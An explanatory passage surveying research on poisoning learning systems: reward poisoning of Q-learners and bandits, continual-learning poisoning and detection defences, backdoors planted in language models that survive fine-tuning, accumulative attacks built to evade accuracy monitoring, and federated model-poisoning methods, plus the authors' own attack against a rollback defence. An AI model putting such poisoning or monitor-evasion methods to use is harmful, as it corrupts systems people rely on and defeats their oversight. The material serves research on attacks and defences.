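The fast adaptive attack solves this by teaching the states in order, beginning with the one furthest from the start. The attacker first uses rewards to lead the learner to that state. When the learner moves in the right direction, the attacker adds just enough reward to give that move the highest score in the learner's table. When the learner makes a wrong move, the attacker lowers that move's score below the right one's. Once the learner arrives, the attacker teaches the target action in the same way, then turns to the next state and leaves the finished one alone. The order matters because a learner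 first taught to go right in the second state from the left would rarely reach the leftmost one.

The attacker has to see the table to do this, both to choose the size of each reward and to know when a lesson has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − e) + (|A|/(1 − e)) × (|A|/e)^k × D

where k is the number of states in which the attacker cares what the learner does, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and e is the probability of exploring. D is the expected length of the hardest trip between two states, for a learner that is trying to make the trip but sometimes moves at random.

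The bound is polynomial in the number of states only under three conditions. The limit Δ must be high enough that it never restricts the attacker's changes. H and D must grow polynomially, as they do on a grid with suitably limited episodes. And k must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies the bound's second term by 20.

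Some environments remain hard to teach in even when the teacher can see the learner's Q-table. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) constructs one in which the learner has to walk down a long corridor to reach the states that matter, and any random move on the way ends its progress until the next episode. Even a teacher who sees the table and sets every reward needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the corridor. If the learner moves at random 10% of the time and the corridor is 50 steps long, it gets through about once in 194 attempts.

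### Is a fixed attack always slow?

According to the abstract of the reward-poisoning paper, non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps. The appendix proves only an upper bound on the number of steps that one non-adaptive attack needs. The bound is proportional to L⁵, where L is the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the appendix shows that it does on the chain. But an upper bound for one attack can't show that all non-adaptive attacks are slow.

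The calculation for the chain does explain why this fixed rule is slow. A learner that has already learned to go right moves left only by accident, on about 5% of its steps. To reach the far left, it needs several of these accidents close together, and each additional state multiplies the expected wait by roughly 19. Solving the appendix's equations for the five-state chain gives an expected wait of about 8,000 steps. In simulation, the fixed rule took 9,430 steps on average with Δ = 0.2.

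The proofs don't rule out that a cleverer fixed rule might avoid the wait. For example, it could make every reward negative. The learner's table starts at zero, so untried actions would look better than tried ones, and the learner might explore the whole chain without anyone leading it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with Δ = 2 and 1,000 runs for each. The cost of the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. Linear growth is better than their theorem guarantees, because the attacker cares about the learner's moves all along the chain, so k grows with the chain's length.

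The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the fixed attack. Zhang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning program to search for good attacks of both kinds, but they found the best adaptive attack by starting the search from a strategy they had designed by hand. When the program searched for an adaptive attack from scratch, it did not find one that taught all the target actions in any of four tests. Its failure to find a fast fixed attack is therefore only modest evidence that none exists.

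The size of the permitted changes also matters. On the five-state chain, the best adaptive attack took 13 steps at Δ = 1, far fewer than the best fixed attack, but at Δ = 0.1 it was no faster than the fixed one. An attacker who can change each reward only slightly can't steer the learner quickly, even if they can see its table.

Watching may also matter more for how fast an attack works than for whether one can succeed with little change to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. It calls an environment attackable if the learner ends up following the target policy in nearly every episode while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test is whether the attacker can find altered rewards that keep the rewards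 for the target actions the same and make every alternative look worse by some margin.

If such rewards exist, the attacker can succeed with a fixed rule that alters the reward only when the learner strays, so it makes fewer changes as the learner strays less often. If they don't exist, a successful attacker has to keep altering rewards at a steady rate throughout training, even against a standard learner with no defences. Such rewards may not exist when two actions have similar features, because the attacker can't make one look worse without doing the same to the other. In simulated control tasks, the test was correct for 97 to 100% of the environments it classed as vulnerable and 88 to 95% of those it classed as robust.

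### When watching pays

A simpler problem provides the lower bound that is missing for the chain. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards, such as K headlines for the same article, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares an attacker who sees each choice before altering the reward with one who has to decide on the alterations before seeing the choice. Both may know all the earlier choices. If the learner knows the attacker's total budget, the first attacker can cause K times as much damage as the second with the same budget.

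The gap can be much larger if the learner doesn't know the budget. An attacker who sees the choice can wait until the learner picks the best headline and then make it look worse than the runner-up. The learner soon stops picking it, so the attacker rarely has to act. An attacker who can't see the choice has to spoil the best headline's reward in every round, in case the learner picks it. For one of the algorithms that Wang and colleagues analyse, an attacker who sees the choice can ruin the learner's performance over T rounds with a budget of about √T, while one who can't see it needs a budget of order T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is a thousand units instead of a million. Choosing partly at random, a common defence, doesn't protect the learner from an attacker who sees the choice before acting.

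On the chain, what the learner has learned so far determines which state it visits next, and therefore what the attacker can teach it. The running average has no such loop. The next honest value does not depend on the current estimate, so the attacker never needs to steer the learner to a particular estimate first. The attacker can react only to random noise, which helps with some aims but not others.

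The results on teaching support this explanation. A teacher who can choose the learner's state and action as well as the reward needs only one step per state. The teacher could plan them all in advance from the starting table, because nothing would depend on the learner's choices. When the learner chooses its own actions, the teacher has to respond to them, and when the learner also has to travel to each state, the teacher has to guide it there.

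A spam filter can have the same kind of loop. If users rarely open their spam folder, they mostly correct mistakes in messages the filter let through, so the current filter determines much of the data used to train the next one. An attacker who learns which messages get through knows where their own corrections can affect training. The loop is more direct in a chatbot that learns from users' votes, because users can only vote on answers the current model gives.

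## Continual learning: which attacks can be defended against in theory

In continual learning, an attacker may control all the training data for a task. Suppose the email provider extends its filter to a new country every month and buys the labelled mail from a different local firm each time. A dishonest firm would supply all of that month's training data, and every later version of the filter would build on the result.

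Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan work out which attacks of this kind a developer can defend against in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study regularisation, which limits forgetting by penalizing a model for moving away from its previous parameters. After task t, the new parameters θ(t) are the θ that minimizes

(average loss on task t) + ½ (θ − θ(t−1))ᵀ H(t) (θ − θ(t−1))

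The loss measures the model's errors on the new task. H(t) is a matrix, chosen by the developer, that sets the penalty for each kind of change. For example, elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalizes changes more heavily for parameters that mattered in earlier tasks.

With one parameter and a squared loss, H is a single number and the rule becomes

θ(t) = cθ(t−1) + (1 − c)y(t), where c = H/(1 + H)

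Here y(t) is the value that task t supplies. At H = 9, this is the running average from earlier sections, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Four kinds of attack

The attacker sees the current model and the current dataset before altering the data, but not the tasks still to come. The developer wants the model's error to shrink to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

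- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays fixed however long training continues.
- **Strength.** The budget M limits the expected squared size of the changes to one task. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T.
- **Pattern.** A shifted attack moves the average of the data. An unshifted one adds noise that averages to zero.

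| Frequency | Strength | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Guaranteed convergence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | "Fast" convergence |

These categories describe what happens as T grows without limit, so we can't use them to classify a real training run. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could belong to either a frequent attack or an infrequent one.

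### Why a steady shift defeats the learner

If each month's mail makes the filter slightly more likely to accept loan offers, the cause may be a dishonest supplier, or users may really want more loan offers. A filter that adapts to changes in what users want will also adapt to the supplier's manipulation.

Hu and Duan's proof uses the one-parameter learner. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task's value. If m(t) is the average error after t tasks, then

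m(T) = Δ + c(1)c(2)…c(T) × (m(0) − Δ)

The developer sets each c(t) by choosing H(t). If the product of the c(t) values shrinks to zero, the estimate ends up Δ too high. If it doesn't, the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even when nobody attacks.

The attacker doesn't need to watch the model, since a static attacker could add the same Δ every time. The result therefore shows a limit on defence without showing any benefit from watching. The error settles at Δ, which may be small, so the attack doesn't necessarily ruin the model.

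In the proof, the attacker poisons every task. The data then look exactly like honest data from a world where the true value is Δ higher, so no other training method could do better. The proof is less informative about an attacker who controls one task in twenty. Plain averaging would leave the estimate only 5% of Δ too high, and a learner that kept every task's value and took the median would do even better if Δ were large.

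The proof for unbounded noise also uses a static attack. Averaging 100 tasks divides the variance of their noise by 100 at best, so an attacker who adds noise with a variance of 100 to each task leaves a variance of at least 1 in the result. If the added variance grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T, adding more tasks never lowers this minimum.

### Telling an attack from a repair

When attacks are infrequent, the developer can look for suspicious tasks and reject them. An unusually large change in the model can be a sign of an attack, but a clean task also causes a large change when it corrects the effects of an earlier attack. Suppose honest values are 0 in the running-average example. A poisoned value of 10 moves a correct estimate from 0 to 1. If earlier attacks have pushed the estimate to 10, a clean value of 0 moves it by the same amount, from 10 to 9.

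Hu and Duan solve this by comparing two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the effect of the model's earlier state. In the one-parameter case, which we worked out from their general formula, the score is proportional to the size of

(latest step) − 0.9 × (previous step) = 0.1 × (latest value − previous value)

The score is 1 when the poisoned value of 10 follows a clean task. When two clean tasks then correct the estimate, the steps are −1 and −0.9, so the score after the second task is 0. The full version uses matrices to restrict the comparison to features that both tasks contain.

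A high score means at least one of the two tasks is suspect. Because it is unclear which one, the defence discards both and restores the model to its state before them. The developer can therefore lose twenty tasks of training to ten isolated attacks.

For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove that the attacker's contribution to the squared error is at most of order K²/(εT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks and ε is the allowed probability of any false alarm. The bound holds for an adaptive attacker, but the proof assumes that all tasks share the same true parameters and that the attacker alters only labels and can't see the next task in advance.

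The guarantee is weak for short training runs. In the one-parameter case with 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned, and ε = 0.05, the bound on the attacker's contribution is 20 times the noise variance of a single task. Without an attack, the squared error would be about one hundredth of that variance. The bound is loose because the alarm threshold is set high enough to prevent false alarms under any noise distribution, at about 45 times the typical clean score. A much lower threshold is enough if the noise rarely takes extreme values.

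An attacker who knows the defence may also be able to get around it. After a rollback, the published algorithm no longer has the history it needs to score the next task. Suppose the attacker poisons three tasks in a row by the same amount. The first triggers a rollback, the second gets no score, and the third raises no alarm because it matches the second. The next clean task does raise the alarm, but the rollback then restores the model that the second poisoned task produced. We constructed this attack ourselves. Hu and Duan's proof doesn't appear to rule it out, because the proof covers the effect of one poisoned task on the score but not a second poisoned task that cancels that effect. The attacker would have to know the defence but wouldn't have to watch the model.

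### When every task may be poisoned

Rejecting suspicious tasks doesn't help if every task is suspicious. But if the poison doesn't shift the average, it only adds noise, which the learner can average out. The attacker's best response is to put the noise where it does the most damage. For example, a spam filter might learn the weight for "invoice" from thousands of emails and the weight for a rare word from a handful, so a few false labels can move the rare word's weight much further.

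Hu and Duan measure this exposure separately for each direction in which the parameters can move. For a task of a given size, it is proportional to

γ/(λ + γ)²

where γ measures how much the task's data reveal about that direction and λ is the price of changing it. With γ = 1, raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts the exposure from 1/4 to 1/16. The attacker puts the whole noise budget into the most exposed direction. The defence raises λ in the most exposed directions until they are all equally sensitive, so none of them is a weak spot. In return, the model learns more slowly in those directions.

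The word "fast" in the table needs qualifying, because the attacker's contribution to the error falls in proportion to 1/T with or without this defence. The defence improves only the constant, and the proof covers only a special case in which the same directions need protection throughout.

In the linear case, the most exposed direction depends on the task's data and on H, but not on the model's current parameters. An attacker who adds unshifted noise therefore needs to see the data but gains nothing from seeing the model. In a shifted attack, the objective includes a term that depends on the current parameters, so an attacker who sees them can push the model further in a direction where it is already wrong, as in the running-average example. Hu and Duan don't measure how much this helps.

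### Tests on images

Hu and Duan tested their defences on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which each contain 50,000 small training images. They shuffled each set and split it into 100 tasks of 500 images. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained model with fixed parameters converted each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier kept learning. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. They compared their defences with elastic weight consolidation and with a replay method based on iCaRL, which stores five or ten old images per class and mixes them into each new task.

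In one test, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. On CIFAR-100, they added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for each image. The task-comparison defence detected all ten attacks on both datasets, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The undefended methods learned more slowly, but their CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed stable enough that staff monitoring only accuracy could have missed the attack, even though the detection score jumped with each attack.

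This was an easy test for the detector because the attacker didn't try to hide. All the tasks also came from one shuffled pool, so the experiments didn't test the detector on a legitimate change of task. A provider that adds Portuguese mail after English mail would want its filter to accept a large change, and these experiments don't show whether the defence would allow that.

In the other CIFAR-100 test, the attacker poisoned every task with unshifted noise, with a budget of 2,000. The sensitivity defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than either standard method. Replay did worse than elastic weight consolidation, probably because it had no penalty to limit the effect of the noise. It had done better when only ten tasks were poisoned, because the stored clean images limited the damage.

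### Poison that makes a model forget

Hu and Duan's theory followed several years of experiments on poison that makes a model forget earlier tasks. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) found that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to harm learners that use regularisation and learners that replay generated examples. *PACOL* (2023) found that false labels did more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training. The attack in *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) used the model's current parameters and the latest task's data, but none of the data from the tasks it made the model forget.

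An attacker can cause forgetting without seeing the model. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees only one task's data. The researchers split CIFAR-100 into six tasks and blurred every image in the fourth. They used Learning without Forgetting, which trains the model to keep its old answers while it learns new ones. The blurring lowered final accuracy across all tasks from 48.8% to 39.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, poisoning one task lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks from 23.0% to 12.5%. When the researchers trained on all the CIFAR-100 tasks together, the same blurring harmed only the classes with blurred images.

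Blurring half of the classes in the poisoned task harmed later tasks more than blurring all the classes, possibly because the model learned to tell blurred images from sharp ones instead of learning what they showed. But the attacker needed almost complete control of the blurred classes, since blurring 80% of their images was much less effective than blurring all of them.

Hu and Duan's developer controls the strength of regularisation through H. When Pawlak and colleagues increased regularisation tenfold, the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1.

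The attack is also hard to notice from accuracy on the current task. A developer usually sets aside some of the new data for testing, and if the supplier has blurred everything, the test images are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues instead measured how much each task changed the network's internal activity, and restored the previous model if the change looked abnormal. At one threshold, this caught 80% of the attacks that blurred the whole task and 60% of those that blurred half of its classes.

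None of these experiments compares an attacker who sees the model with an otherwise identical one who doesn't. Abbasi and colleagues' attack may be stronger because it uses the current parameters, but Pawlak and colleagues' results show that an attacker can do serious damage without them.

### Replay as protection and as a target

Storing old examples can keep poison in one task from harming later ones. When Pawlak and colleagues gave an otherwise unprotected learner a memory of 2,000 clean images, blurring the fourth CIFAR-100 task reduced accuracy on that task from 42.9% to zero, but accuracy on later tasks didn't fall (64.7%, compared with 64.3% without poison). They point out that this case is unrealistically favourable, because an attacker who can poison only one task can't have poisoned anything already in the memory.

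If an attacker corrupts the memory, the model may train on the same poison repeatedly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes this risk for software that detects network attacks, where someone who changes the stored labels once can influence every later update without access to the model's parameters. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani, 2026) shows that an attack can work even when the stored data is clean. An insider who only chooses which stored examples the model replays can reduce the final accuracy of a standard replay method on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 29.3%.

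### Backdoors and the cost of remembering

Forgetting can help the developer when the poison is a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing types of backdoor in an image classifier's first task, and all of them failed after two or three new tasks. They then designed backdoors that use the parts of the network that change least, and these survived under both regularisation and replay. But their attacker tampers with the training code or controls the training of a whole task, which goes beyond poisoning data.

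Language models face a similar problem. Developers train them in several stages, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each stage may have its own attacker. Users often train the models further after release. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor before release and never sees the model again. The attacker chooses the trigger so that ordinary training on the task also tends to strengthen the backdoor.

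They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a backdoor that made it refuse to classify the sentiment of a text. Further training on clean sentiment data reduced the success rate of a more conventional trigger from 100% to 4%, but the new trigger still worked every time. They then trained the model on mathematics and programming. Without any sentiment data, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions also dropped to 81%. When they replayed clean sentiment examples to prevent this forgetting, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time.

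## Experiments on small online learners and federated learning

Suppose a spammer knows the next 400 messages a spam filter will receive, in order, and can rewrite 40 of them. The filter updates after each message. Wang and Chaudhuri ran the first systematic experiments on this kind of problem.

### Where to strike in a known stream

The experiments used linear classifiers trained on streams of 400 examples from four datasets. One dataset contained real spam, two contained images (handwritten 1s and 7s in one, sandals and boots in the other), and the fourth was artificial. Each classifier had learned from clean data before the stream began, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when nobody attacked.

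The attacker has to work out how rewriting message 50 would change the filter after 350 more messages have adjusted it. Wang and Chaudhuri trace the effect of a small change through every later update to get a gradient, the direction in which to alter an example for the fastest gain. The attacker uses these gradients to push the model towards a classifier that gets every label backwards. Maximizing errors directly works less well because the search can stall at a classifier that gives the same answer to everything.

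Trying every way to pick 40 messages out of 400 is infeasible, so Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the largest effect, until it reaches the limit on altered examples. The interval attack searches for the best unbroken run of examples to alter. The teach-and-reinforce attack rewrites a block at the start of the stream to teach the model the wrong rule, then rewrites more examples at regular intervals so the model doesn't unlearn it.

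The incremental and interval attacks chose different parts of the stream depending on the learning rate and the attacker's aim:

| Learning rate | Only the final model matters | Every model along the way matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Slow decay (1/√t) | End | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Fast decay (1/t) | Start | Start |

With fast decay, the first example gets a step about 400 times as large as the last one's. Poison at the start therefore moves the model a long way, and the clean examples that follow can barely correct it. The attacks did more damage to learners with fast decay than to the others. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest avoiding methods in which a few examples determine the model, perhaps by averaging the models from the second half of training, but they didn't test this defence.

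In the experiments, one baseline attacker ignored the order of the stream, creating poison with a method for ordinary datasets and putting it in random positions. The best of the three online attacks did more damage than this attacker and more than another who only flipped labels.

But this gap measures how much the attacker gains from knowing the order, not from watching the model. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless cites the experiment as an example of attackers who adjust their poison to the model's current state.

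### Attackers who see only the past

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments doesn't know what data will come next. In their simplest test, the learner sorts numbers into two groups and keeps a running estimate of each group's centre. The honest numbers cluster around −1 and +1. The learner's estimates start at −2 and +2, so honest data would pull them inwards, but the attacker wants them to move out to −3 and +3. The attacker pays for every alteration and for every step on which the estimates are in the wrong place. Over 500 steps, the total costs were:

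| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimizes the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Planning: looks 100 steps ahead and replans every step | 1,265 |
| Learned: follows a rule found by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant: knows all 500 numbers in advance | 1,256 |

The planning attacker came within 1% of the clairvoyant one, so keeping future data secret would have given this learner almost no protection against an attacker who had a good idea of what typical data looked like.

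The greedy attacker achieved only 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving, even though it saw the current model as well as the planning attacker did. A large alteration sets the attacker back at first and helps only later, so an attacker who considers one step at a time never makes it. The planning attacker made large alterations early on, then small ones to hold the estimates in place.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tests on real data, each 300 steps long. In several, the planning attacker did worse over the first 50 steps or so than if it had done nothing. It matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, limits on computing time meant it could look only 20 steps ahead, and the learned rule did better.

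These results show that planning helps the attacker, but they don't show that the attacker needs to see the model. The planning attacker knows the starting model and the update rule, and every example passes through it, so it could calculate each new state of the model. The attack would be the same if the learner hid its parameters after the first step. The attacker would need to observe the model only if it didn't know the update rule, if training involved some randomness, or if other people's data reached the learner without passing through the attacker.

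The experiments don't include an attacker who can't see the incoming data either. In the test with two groups, such an attacker might still have done well with a fixed schedule of alterations. Each number moves an estimate by at most 1% of the distance between the two, so random differences between the numbers largely cancel out and the path of the estimates is easy to predict.

### A quiet phase before the collapse

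A company that trains a model on live data may stop training when accuracy starts to fall. Pang and colleagues designed an attack to evade this monitoring. The attacker prepares the model over many steps without reducing its accuracy much, then ruins it with a single batch of data.

If the learner takes one step on a batch B with learning rate β, the loss on test data changes by approximately

−β × (gradient on the test data) · (gradient on B)

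The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors, which is positive when they point in similar directions. In normal training the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the loss falls. The attacker moves the parameters to a point where the product is strongly negative for one chosen batch, the trigger. Each poisoned update is therefore designed to resemble an honest one, so that accuracy holds up, and to make the product for the trigger batch more negative.

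Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 data for 20,000 steps and then attacked it in a simulation of federated learning. A single poisoned batch without preparation lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. After 1,000 steps of preparation, accuracy was still 82.1%, but one step on the trigger batch cut it to 27.7%. The trigger batch was clean, so staff who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

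The preparation takes time. When Pang and colleagues varied its length, the clean trigger did no damage after 50 steps but cut accuracy to 42% after 500. Restoring the last copy of the model from before the collapse would probably not solve the problem, because that copy would already be prepared and so vulnerable to the same batch. The staff would have to go back to a copy from before the quiet phase, but they could hardly tell from the accuracy record when that phase began.

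The attack is much weaker when the attacker can only make small changes to images. The trigger then lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, or about 6 points when the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch. In the federated simulation, by contrast, the attacker effectively chose the whole combined update at each step of the quiet phase. These steps made up less than 5% of training, but no honest update could counteract them.

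*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) attributes the attack's stealth to spreading its effect over many states of the model, so that no single example needs a conspicuous change. The attacker uses the current parameters at every step, but it also has to know the trigger batch in advance, which makes it partly clairvoyant. The comparison between 72.1% and 27.7% is also one between a single poisoned step and a thousand, so much of the difference may come from the extra poison.

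### Federated learning

Federated learning would let the email provider train its filter on messages that stay on users' phones. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, divide a round of training into three steps:

1. The server sends the current filter to all the phones, or to a random selection.
2. Each phone trains the filter on its own messages and sends the new parameters back.
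3. The server combines the results into the next shared filter.

A spammer who controls one of these phones receives the filter's parameters whenever the server selects that phone. The spammer can also send back any numbers they like, including ones that no set of emails would have produced. Researchers call this model poisoning. It gives the attacker more power than corrupting the training data does, so results about it may overstate what a data poisoner could achieve.

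If the server takes a plain average, an attacker who controls one phone can move the result anywhere. With 100 phones, the attacker can shift a parameter by 1 by sending a value that is off by 100. Servers can instead use robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of unusual values. One rule takes the median of each parameter. Another, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum uses only the phone whose parameters are closest to those of its nearest neighbours. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of phones and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of their parameters.

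### Hiding among honest differences

These rules work best against attackers who send extreme values. But honest phones also send different values from one another, because they train on different messages, so an attacker can send harmful values that fall within the normal range.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far malicious participants can shift the median. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious and want to raise it. To form a majority, they need two honest participants with values higher than theirs. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 4% of them lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is enough to supply those two. So if the malicious participants all send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, that value will probably become the median. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation by first training honestly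 on their own data, so they don't need to see the honest participants' values.

Much smaller shifts are also harmful. With 20% of participants malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45% of its original value under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging, because the honest majority diluted the shift. But the server can't safely go back to averaging, because a single participant could then control the result.

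The same trick can plant a backdoor. With 24% of participants malicious, Baruch and colleagues trained a digit classifier to classify any image with a bright square in the corner as a zero. The backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time under all three robust rules, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point.

Fang and colleagues tailor the attack to the server's rule and recalculate it every round. The attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way as hard as the rule allows. They tested this with 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The table shows the classifier's error rates:

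| Server's rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attacker sees only its own devices | Attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

In the label-flipping attack, the malicious devices trained on data whose labels the attacker had changed in advance. The attack had almost no effect, but this doesn't prove that fixed attacks are weak, because these devices had to send back whatever their training produced, while the devices in the last two columns could send anything.

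The last two columns isolate the value of seeing the honest devices' data and updates. Both attackers see the shared model and can send anything, but only one has this additional knowledge. Under a trimmed mean, the knowledge raises the added error from 11 points to 40. Under Krum it adds little, because the attacker already does well without it.

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) choose a harmful direction and then search for the largest step that still looks normal. In their Min-Max attack, for example, the malicious update can't be further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker can calculate this limit without knowing which rule the server uses. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still lists this attack and the one by Baruch and colleagues as the modern ways to get past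 common defences.

### Small pushes that add up

A server that checks each round separately may not detect a shift of one standard deviation. Over many rounds, the random differences between honest participants cancel out, but a shift that is always in the same direction adds up.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that aggregation rules that ignore earlier rounds can fail for this reason, however long training lasts. Its defence uses momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its recent updates instead of the latest one. The server also limits how far any participant can move the combined update from the previous round's.

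Momentum helps by reducing the random variation in honest participants' updates. If the running average gives a weight of 0.9 to the past and 0.1 to the new update, and an honest participant's random errors are independent from round to round, averaging multiplies the standard deviation of those errors by √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23. An attacker who has to stay within the normal spread can then deviate less than a quarter as far as without momentum.

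But momentum can't remove lasting differences between participants. If one phone receives mostly Portuguese mail and another mostly English, their updates will keep pointing in different directions no matter how many rounds they average over. *GuardFed* (2025) reports that robust aggregation protects considerably less well when participants' data differ, especially against attacks that adapt and try to stay hidden.

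### When reacting makes an attack weaker

An attacker who recalculates the best move every round can undo their own work. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) tracked this in an attack by Fang and colleagues. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed the direction in which it pushed about 10% of the model's parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later it reversed more than 40% per round, so the pushes largely cancelled out and the model recovered.

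In PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues' own attack, the attacker randomly decides before training starts whether to push each parameter up or down, and never changes these choices. The attacker aims to move the model so far in this random direction that it stops working.

The attacker watches the model only to decide how hard to push it in a chosen direction. The attacker roughly estimates the size of a normal update from the change in the shared model since the last round, and also checks how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out all the poison, about half would have done so by chance. Unless the share is clearly higher than half, the attacker multiplies the strength of the push by 0.7 and tries again.

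Xie and colleagues added 240 fake participants to 1,200 real ones. When the server combined updates using a trimmed mean, the error rate on handwritten digits was 2% without an attack, 6% under Fang and colleagues' attack and 89% under PoisonedFL. Fang and colleagues' attacker did less damage despite having far more information, since it knew the server's rule and saw every honest participant's update. But on a dataset of customers' purchases, their attack was stronger under the same rule, with an error rate of 70% compared with 54% for PoisonedFL.

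This is consistent with the principle that the best adaptive attack is at least as good as the best static one, because Fang and colleagues' attacker reacts to the model but plans only one round ahead, like the greedy attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Keeping to a fixed direction amounts to a crude long-term plan, which worked better here than planning carefully for one round at a time.

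### How many phones can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments give the attacker control of about 20% of the participants, which would be 200,000 phones in a system with a million. Fang and colleagues found that their attack started to work only when the attacker controlled more than 10 to 15%.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argued that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker controls a large share of the devices in a commercial system. They put the realistic share at about 0.1% or less, and found that simple defences kept the damage small at that level. They also doubted that an attacker could coordinate a large number of compromised devices without anyone noticing.

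An attacker who controls only a small share of devices also sees the model less often. Suppose 50 of 50,000 phones are malicious and the server picks 500 phones at random for each round. The chance that it picks none of the 50 is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%. The attacker would then receive the shared model in only about 40% of rounds, and would usually have just one or two phones to respond with in those rounds.

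One of the two main replies to this argument comes from Xie and colleagues, who point out that an attacker doesn't have to break into real phones, because software on a laptop can imitate them. This makes a 20% share easier to get, but the provider can guard against it by checking that each participant is a real device.

The other reply is that the attacker may not need to coordinate anything. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers malware that infects many phones and works independently on each. On each phone, the malware sees only that phone's data and the shared models it receives. To judge how large a malicious update could be and still look normal, it measures how much the shared model changes from round to round. Mouri and colleagues reason that once training settles down, two honest participants' models differ by about as much as the shared model changes in a round.

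Watching the model can therefore at least partly replace spying on other participants. On handwritten digits, XFED reduced accuracy by 79 percentage points against the FLAME defence. The Min-Max attack reduced it by 34 points, even though its attacker could see the updates on every compromised device. Under a trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack was still stronger, reducing accuracy by 21 points compared with XFED's 15. The FLTrust defence limited XFED's damage to less than 9 points in every test, but it requires the server to have its own small set of trustworthy data.

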